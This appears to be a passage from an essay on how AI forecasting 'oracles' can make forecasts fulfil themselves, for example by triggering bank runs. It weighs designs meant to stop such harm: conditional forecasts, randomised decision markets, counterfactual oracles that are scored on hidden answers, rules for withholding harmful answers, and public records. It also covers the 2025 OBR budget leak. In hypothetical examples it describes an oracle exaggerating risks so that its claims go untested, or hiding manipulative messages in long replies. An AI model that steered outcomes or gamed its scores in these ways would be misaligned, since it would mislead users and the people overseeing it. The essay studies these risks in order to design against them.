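People who hear an answer in private also have less reason to give it extra weight. Morris and Shin's investors put too much weight on a public forecast because each knew that the others had seen it. Their model can be changed so that each investor believes a share π of the others received the same answer. If the answer contains a share s of her information, and r is still the weight she puts on matching others, her weight on it becomes

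s / (1 − rπ(1 − s)).

With the earlier figures, s = 20% and r = ¾, the results are as follows.

| Share of other investors she thinks heard the same answer | Weight she gives it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 75% | 36% |
| 100% | 50% |

Answering each user privately almost removes the problem when few people use the oracle, or when users don't think about who else is asking. Once everyone knows that nearly everyone asks the same system, its private answers have the same effect as a public announcement. This applies to bank runs too, because depositors fear one another's withdrawals only if they think the others have also heard the warning.

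A central bank says the same thing to every listener, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on who is asking and how. In an experiment in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, details that had no bearing on the payoff changed a model's investment recommendations. If such details vary from user to user, the answers vary too, and users are less likely to act alike. But in a week of frightening headlines, many users will put the same worries into their questions, and a model that reacts to tone could push them all towards selling. Varied answers also make a track record hard to check, because there is no single forecast for an outsider to compare with the outcome.

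An oracle will also forecast far more things than a central bank, which publishes figures for inflation, growth and a few other quantities that hundreds of analysts study. People can ask an AI about a small company, a local housing market or one particular bank. Hardly anybody asks most of these questions, so the answers change nothing. But sometimes the few people who ask are the ones who decide the outcome, such as a small company's possible investors. The economists' lessons then apply more strongly than in the markets they studied, because the forecast could move the outcome more than any national forecast does, and there may be no other forecast to reveal its errors.

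The lessons about promises mostly don't apply to an oracle that only answers questions, because unlike a central bank, it can't commit to anything. In Campbell's terms, its guidance is entirely Delphic, so users can take it as a prediction without wondering whether it is also a pledge. The disadvantage is that an oracle whose forecast does damage can only issue another forecast, whereas a central bank that starts a panic can also cut rates or lend to banks.

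Central banks also have to answer to the public. Australia's central bank reviewed its failed guidance and its governor apologised, and the Bank of England now publishes studies of its own errors. Most AI companies have no such duty, and their revenue depends on what users do. Fybish and Susnjak describe research on "performative power", a firm's ability to steer people through its predictions, possibly towards whatever is most profitable. Harford has similar worries about accurate forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies. He cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz's point that a forecaster can be certain where people will be tomorrow only by forcing them to go there. A central bank can also be tempted to steer its listeners, but its target is set in public and legislators can question it, so there is more reason to worry about an AI company's incentives.

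### Reasons to expect small effects

People often ignore forecasts, including their own. In 2021 Stefano Giglio and colleagues found that investors who expected returns to be one percentage point higher held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their money in shares. If an oracle can influence people only by changing beliefs like these, its influence will be modest. Spiro followed 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and found no clear sign that the community had moved towards the models' answers. But the study compared forecasts from just before the launch with those from about two months later, when few people can have been relying on the model, and it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

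This inertia may not last if people let AI trade for them. *Dissecting AI Trading* finds that AI traders, unlike people, trade closely in line with what they expect. Where an investor would have read a forecast and done nothing, their AI agent might sell within seconds. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, whose work Hansen and Lee cite, expect this speed to make future crises more intense.

Competition between models is a partial safeguard, for the reasons already given. Disagreement between two models also shows users that the answer is uncertain, which a single trusted oracle would not. Competition helps only if people consult more than one model, or at least if different people consult different models.

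The strongest protection probably comes from traders who bet against predictable crowds. If AI users push a share worth $100 up to $104, traders who notice can sell at $104 and buy back later for less, and their selling limits the rise. Granville's followers lost their power over the market for much the same reason. Human forecasters already posed this danger, as when the human-written Citrini memo alarmed investors in February 2026.

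Betting against the crowd works when the share is still worth $100 regardless of the forecast and some traders know it. If traders consult the same AI models, they may make the same mistake. If the forecast has frightened away a company's lenders, the company is now worth less, and a trader who buys its shares will lose money. Betting against a bank run offers hardly any profit, because a depositor who leaves her money in the bank earns a little interest if it survives and may lose her savings if it doesn't.

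## How could an influential AI forecaster be designed and its forecasts released?

When traders have no reason to correct a harmful forecast, as in a bank run, the people who build the forecaster and publish its answers have to prevent the harm. They can change what they ask it, how they reward it, or who sees its answers and when.

### Separate forecasts for each action

In the epidemic example, where no single number could be right, an oracle could publish two conditional forecasts, a 100% chance of an epidemic if officials do nothing and a 0% chance if they act. The officials then act, and no epidemic comes. Both forecasts are correct, and they would have been correct even if the officials had ignored them.

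This works because the forecast affects the epidemic only through the officials' decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists when we know which things influence which, but not how. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and no hidden factor can influence both the action and the outcome.

Either condition can easily fail. If families stay at home because they read that an epidemic is certain unless officials act, the forecast lowers the risk through families as well as officials. The oracle would then have to make four forecasts, one for each combination of what officials and families do, and with ten yes-or-no conditions it would need 1,024. Boeken and colleagues accept that it may be hard to show in practice that a forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision. Officials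 may also act on secret reports that a disease is unusually dangerous. The outbreaks they act on will then be worse than average, and how much worse depends on how readily the forecast persuades them to act. An oracle could correctly forecast that a bank will fail if 80% of its depositors withdraw, but a depositor mainly wants to know whether that many will withdraw.

A conditional forecast can also be checked only against the outcome of the action somebody takes. In the earlier hospital example, the oracle could exaggerate the danger of extra care because staff then withheld the care and so never tested the claim. Boeken and colleagues prove that even if a correct conditional forecast exists, no standard scoring rule always gives it the best score.

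One of their remedies is to reward the oracle mainly for good results, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. Suppose the hospital's oracle earns 1 point for each patient who survives and up to 0.5 points for an accurate forecast. Extra care raises the chance of survival from 10% to 80%, so if the oracle talked staff out of it, it would lose 0.7 points per patient on average and gain at most 0.5. The hospital has to know beforehand that its best option beats the others by more than the bonus. It also has to define a good result, which is easier for a patient than for an economy.

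### Choosing at random

In a decision market, forecasters bet on what would happen under each possible action, and a decision-maker uses the prices to choose one. Yiling Chen and three co-authors worked out in 2011 when honesty pays in such a market. As *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) states their theorem, the decision-maker has to choose at random, with some chance of taking every action. She also divides the score for the action she takes by φ, the probability she gave it. With two actions, the expected score is

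φ₁ × (S₁/φ₁) + φ₂ × (S₂/φ₂) = S₁ + S₂,

where S₁ and S₂ are the expected scores of the two forecasts. The probabilities cancel, so a forecaster gains nothing by making one action more likely.

Suppose the hospital takes the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. As before, 20% of patients die with extra care and 90% die without it. Lower Brier scores are better.

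| Forecast death rate with extra care | Expected score, undivided | Expected score, divided by φ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 95% (false) | 0.10 | 0.81 |

Choosing treatments at random doesn't by itself remove the forecaster's incentive to lie. The hospital must also divide each score by the probability of choosing that treatment, so that the few patients who test the false forecast count a hundred times as much.

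The drawback is that 10 of every 1,000 patients go without care that staff believe they need, and about seven of those 10 die as a result. The hospital could lower this share from 1% to 0.1%, but Hudson points out that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the probabilities as long as they trust that every action could be chosen. That trust may be hard to earn. A government that randomly drew "let the epidemic spread" would probably draw again, and forecasters who expected this could safely lie about that option.

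There may be ways to avoid the deliberate bad choices. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* finds that a fixed decision rule can work, under some technical conditions, if several forecasters report at the same time. None of them knows what the others will say, so each sees some chance of every decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores forecasters on observable stand-ins for each action's consequences, so their scores don't depend on the decision. For example, a hospital might score forecasts about extra care against the outcomes of similar patients elsewhere who receive it. This method works only as well as the stand-ins match the real consequences.

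### Hiding some of the answers

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed one that learns from answers people never see. Usually the system shuts the oracle down without any reward and then shows people the answer. Occasionally, at random, it hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The reward is

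reward = I × S,

where S is a proper score and I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

A hidden answer can't affect the outcome, so the oracle gains nothing by trying to steer it, and an honest forecast again has the best expected score. The oracle also can't choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts, because the event has only one true probability when nobody hears an answer.

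If the system hides 1% of answers, 10,000 questions give about 100 scored ones, enough for a rough check. If the oracle answers "50%" to all 100 questions and is right about the odds, the share of events that happen will typically be within about five percentage points of 50%. Halving that error would take 40,000 questions. Users also have to go without the hidden answers, some of which they may badly need.

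An influential oracle also has to hide an answer from everyone. If thousands of depositors ask a chatbot whether their bank will fail, hiding one depositor's answer barely changes the chatbot's influence. It would have to refuse every question about that bank, however worded, until the outcome was known. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question whose answer the first has hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had heard the second one's answer. A rival company's oracle would cause the same problem. The automated scorer needs an outcome to measure, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

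Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". The answer assumes that nobody reads it, and anyone who reads it knows that this is false. In the first example, a counterfactual oracle would announce that the bank has a 10% chance of failure, and the announcement would raise that chance to 16%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's own simulation shows this error. They trained a small neural network on hidden forecasts of the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The correct public forecast was 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

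*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) replies that when we ask about risks, we want forecasts that defeat themselves. In the epidemic example, officials would do nothing without a forecast, so the counterfactual oracle announces 100%. The officials then act and prevent the epidemic, which makes the forecast useful because it described an outcome they could avoid. Officials who steer inflation need the same kind of forecast. But if they would follow their own economists' advice without the oracle, it will predict the results of that advice rather than of doing nothing.

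This reply is good for warnings to someone who can act on them, but it doesn't help a depositor who wants to know what will happen to her money now that everyone has heard the forecast. To answer her, the oracle needs to know the response function. A good way to estimate it is to hide some forecasts at random and compare outcomes with those for public forecasts, which separates the forecasts' influence from the oracle's foresight. Among 10,000 banks like the one in the first example, about 10% of those with hidden forecasts would fail, compared with about 16% of those with public ones. With 100 hidden forecasts, the standard error of this six-point gap is about three points, so a reliable estimate would take several hundred hidden forecasts.

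Some designs let users see every answer. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the oracle's answers disappear only in an imagined world it uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a predictor to assume its answer has no influence, though no real outcome tests that assumption. The paper also warns that if the assumption contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could seem valid.

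### Withholding harmful answers

Even an honest, correct forecast can do damage, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds a second copy of the AI to judge whether revealing an answer would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues turn this into a rule. The system withholds an answer if

log-odds of harm with the answer − log-odds of harm without it > α,

where the designers choose α and the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For the first bank, publishing the correct forecast of 25% raises the chance of failure from 10% to 25%, which triples the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3. A system that allowed the odds no more than to double would withhold this forecast.

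However, refusing to answer can also reveal information. Suppose 5% of banks are in danger and the oracle refuses questions about those banks but answers questions about all the others. Depositors will soon learn to withdraw their money whenever it refuses. To keep the chance that a bank is in danger after a refusal down to 10%, the oracle would also have to refuse nearly half of all questions about sound banks. Refusing every question of this type would be simpler, but it would also eliminate all the reassuring answers.

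The rule also relies on the AI to predict harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. Their proof does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This stops the oracle from hiding a manipulative message in a long reply, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because answering "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail may be enough to start a run on it.

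### Release times and the 2025 budget leak

Someone who sees an influential forecast before everyone else can profit from it. The USDA therefore publishes its main crop reports at noon, Washington time, on dates it fixes in advance. Its analysts finish the reports in a locked area with no outside communication. The department tightened its security after one of its statisticians was caught passing cotton figures to speculators in 1905. Until 2018, reporters could see the reports early if they held their stories until noon. The department ended this access because news agencies could get the figures to traders a second or two before the public could download them.

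Britain had a larger failure on 26 November 2025. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent official forecaster of the UK's public finances, normally publishes its forecast on Budget day after the Chancellor's speech, but this one became available almost an hour before the speech began. The BBC (2025) reported that journalists found it by guessing its web address, which followed the pattern of earlier ones.

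Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later examined the website's logs. According to its report, *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), what was almost certainly a program had been requesting the file about once a minute since the previous afternoon, with two long breaks. The first download came at 11:35. Reuters published its first alert at 11:41, after only 13 downloads. The OBR's web developer renamed the file at 12:07, but copies remained on other servers, and people downloaded the forecast at least 24,701 times. The NCSC also found 16 early downloads of the March 2025 forecast, which had caused no alarm at the time.

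Jackson (2025), in *Gilts swing as Budget reveals more fiscal headroom but growth downgrades*, reports that the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.50% to 4.42% within minutes of the leak. By the end of the speech it was back to about 4.47%, according to IPE, a pensions magazine. A fall of 0.08 percentage points raises the price of such a bond by about 0.6%. Someone who bought £100 million of them before the news spread could therefore briefly have been about £600,000 ahead, though the website's logs can't show whether anyone did this.

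City AM's *Budget documents accessed thousands of times before release* reports that the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned after the leak. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) confirms that its market-sensitive forecasts now appear on the government's central website. Publishing them there makes access fairer but doesn't make the forecasts less influential. Bond prices reacted to the forecast's contents, and without the leak they would probably have reacted an hour later.

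An AI company could adopt similar rules for sensitive subjects such as bank failures. It could update its forecasts at fixed times, give every user the same figure until the next update, and forbid staff who see the figure early from trading on it. Economists could then measure how prices move after each update.

But releasing an answer to everyone at once turns it into a public signal, and investors give an answer more weight when they think others have heard it too. Fixed release times are therefore better suited to forecasts that are valuable to see early, such as crop estimates, than to forecasts that could start a run.

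The leak also revived a debate about when to publish. On Budget day, the OBR publishes one forecast that assumes no new policies and another that includes them, much like the two forecasts for the epidemic. The Dutch government's forecaster publishes a forecast before the budget, when people can still argue about what should be in it. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) rejects this for Britain because it would fuel speculation and deprive ministers of private space to consider their options. The concern about speculation is not very convincing, since the review admits that there is already plenty and that some of it proves reasonably accurate.

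### Ranges, scenarios and competing forecasters

Forecasters can also make their forecasts less specific or less firm. Heitzig's range stops the oracle from choosing between correct answers, and the Bank of England's scenarios draw attention to what might go wrong. Both make it harder to hold the forecaster to account. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, gives the example of a teacher who tells a student that she will pass if she studies three hours a day. Her passing would discredit a flat prediction that she will fail, but not this conditional one. But Levmore thinks the flat prediction is more likely to make her study.

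Using several forecasters limits the damage from one model's mistakes, and zero-sum scoring removes their reward for steering a decision-maker. Hudson also proposes choosing an action on which their forecasts differ whenever there is one. In theory, this makes the forecasts honest for every action, including those nobody would otherwise take. But even tiny errors would make the forecasts differ, so the decision would be close to random.

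Competition among oracles doesn't stop a bank run either. If five oracles give different probabilities that a bank will fail, nervous depositors may withdraw their money because of the highest estimate, or because they expect other depositors to.

### Public records

A public record could show each of an oracle's forecasts, when it was made, how many people received it and what effect the developers expected it to have. For the first bank, the entry would give a 10% chance of failure if the forecast was not published and 25% if it was. Only the second figure could be checked against what happened, unless the company sometimes withheld its forecasts.

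Levmore warns that a forecaster could give different audiences different forecasts and later point to whichever came true. A complete record would also prevent this. The company would have to remove users' private details from the record. It would also have to delay entries about sensitive subjects, since publishing an entry reveals the forecast in it.

### Legal responsibility

Levmore, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that it is hard to identify good forecasters or discipline bad ones when people react to their forecasts. If a teacher predicts that a student will fail, and the student responds by studying harder and passes, the teacher looks like a bad forecaster. A court that punished false forecasts would punish this teacher, while a person whose rumour destroyed a sound bank could point out that the bank did fail. Levmore concludes that one can properly test a forecaster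 only on natural events or on forecasts that nobody hears or acts on, and only over many trials. Armstrong and O'Rourke's hidden answers would provide such a test.

Levmore's main example is the investor Warren Buffett. Suppose Buffett avoids private equity firms, which invest in companies whose shares don't trade publicly, and other investors follow him. The firms then have less money, so they buy only their best prospects. If they have ten prospects that would return 14%, 13% and so on down to 5%, buying all ten earns an average of 9.5%. With half the money, they buy the top five and earn 12%. Buffett's low opinion of private equity has improved its returns, and investors may wrongly decide that he has lost his touch. Levmore acknowledges that this theory is hard to test, because few such firms have long histories and their risks are hard to measure.

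Forecasters' behaviour also depends on their goals. Levmore expects a forecaster who wants to maximise earnings to keep selling advice until it is barely better than the market's, and one who wants to be remembered as great to stop earlier. A forecaster whose wealth depends on the whole economy can accept looking wrong. Most AI companies are probably closest to the forecaster who maximises earnings, because they earn more when more people use their models.

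The essay deliberately ends without proposing a policy, although it suggests in passing that the law might reward investors who don't join a run. Like deposit insurance, such a reward would weaken people's response to a forecast without restricting the forecaster.

Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that forecasts that shape events place new responsibilities on developers, deployers and regulators. Even if accuracy is a poor test of whether a company has met these responsibilities, courts could judge its conduct by asking whether it published what its model produced, whether anyone there traded on the forecast first, and whether it had considered the likely effects. A good public record would help answer all three questions.

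### Bans and private warnings

A ban on AI forecasts of bank failures would be even easier to evade than the American ban on official cotton price forecasts. Users could ask about a bank's losses and cash instead, or run an open model on their own computers. A ban would also suppress accurate warnings.

A narrower rule might require a company whose oracle finds a bank in danger to tell only the bank's supervisors. Supervisors who hear first can arrange a rescue or an orderly closure, while depositors who hear first can protect themselves only by withdrawing their money. Senator Schumer could have warned IndyMac's regulators this way by keeping his letter private. But the public would have to trust the supervisors to act, and an official at IndyMac's regulator had let the bank look healthier than it was.

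### Which remedies have people tested?

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost or weakness | Tested or proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts | No single forecast is correct | Nobody can check forecasts for actions not taken | Tested in part: official forecasters use them |
| Random choice with weighted scores | False forecasts for actions not taken | Some people deliberately get a worse option | Proposed, with proofs |
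| Zero-sum scoring | Steering towards predictable actions | Forecasters may share another goal | Tested in toy simulations |
| Hidden answers | Rewards for influence, and a choice of correct forecasts | The answer describes a world that didn't hear it | Tested in a toy simulation |
| Withholding harmful answers | Correct forecasts that do damage | A refusal can act as a warning | Proposed |
| Heitzig's range | The oracle's freedom to choose | The range may be too wide to use | Proposed, with proofs |
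| Fixed, simultaneous release | Unfair early access | Everyone may react at once | Tested for official statistics, not for AI oracles |
| Scenarios | Too much trust in one forecast | Hard to check | Tested in part: the Bank of England has used them since 2025 |
| Several forecasters | One model's mistakes reaching everyone | Different models can make similar mistakes | Tested for accuracy, not for influence |
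| Public records of forecasts and expected effects | Mistaking influence for foresight | Needs some hidden forecasts | Records tested, expected effects only proposed |
| Legal duties about conduct | Careless or self-interested forecasts | Harm is hard to trace to a forecast | Proposed |
| Bans | All influence from the banned forecasts | Easy to evade, and useful warnings disappear | Tested on US cotton prices, 1929–2008 |
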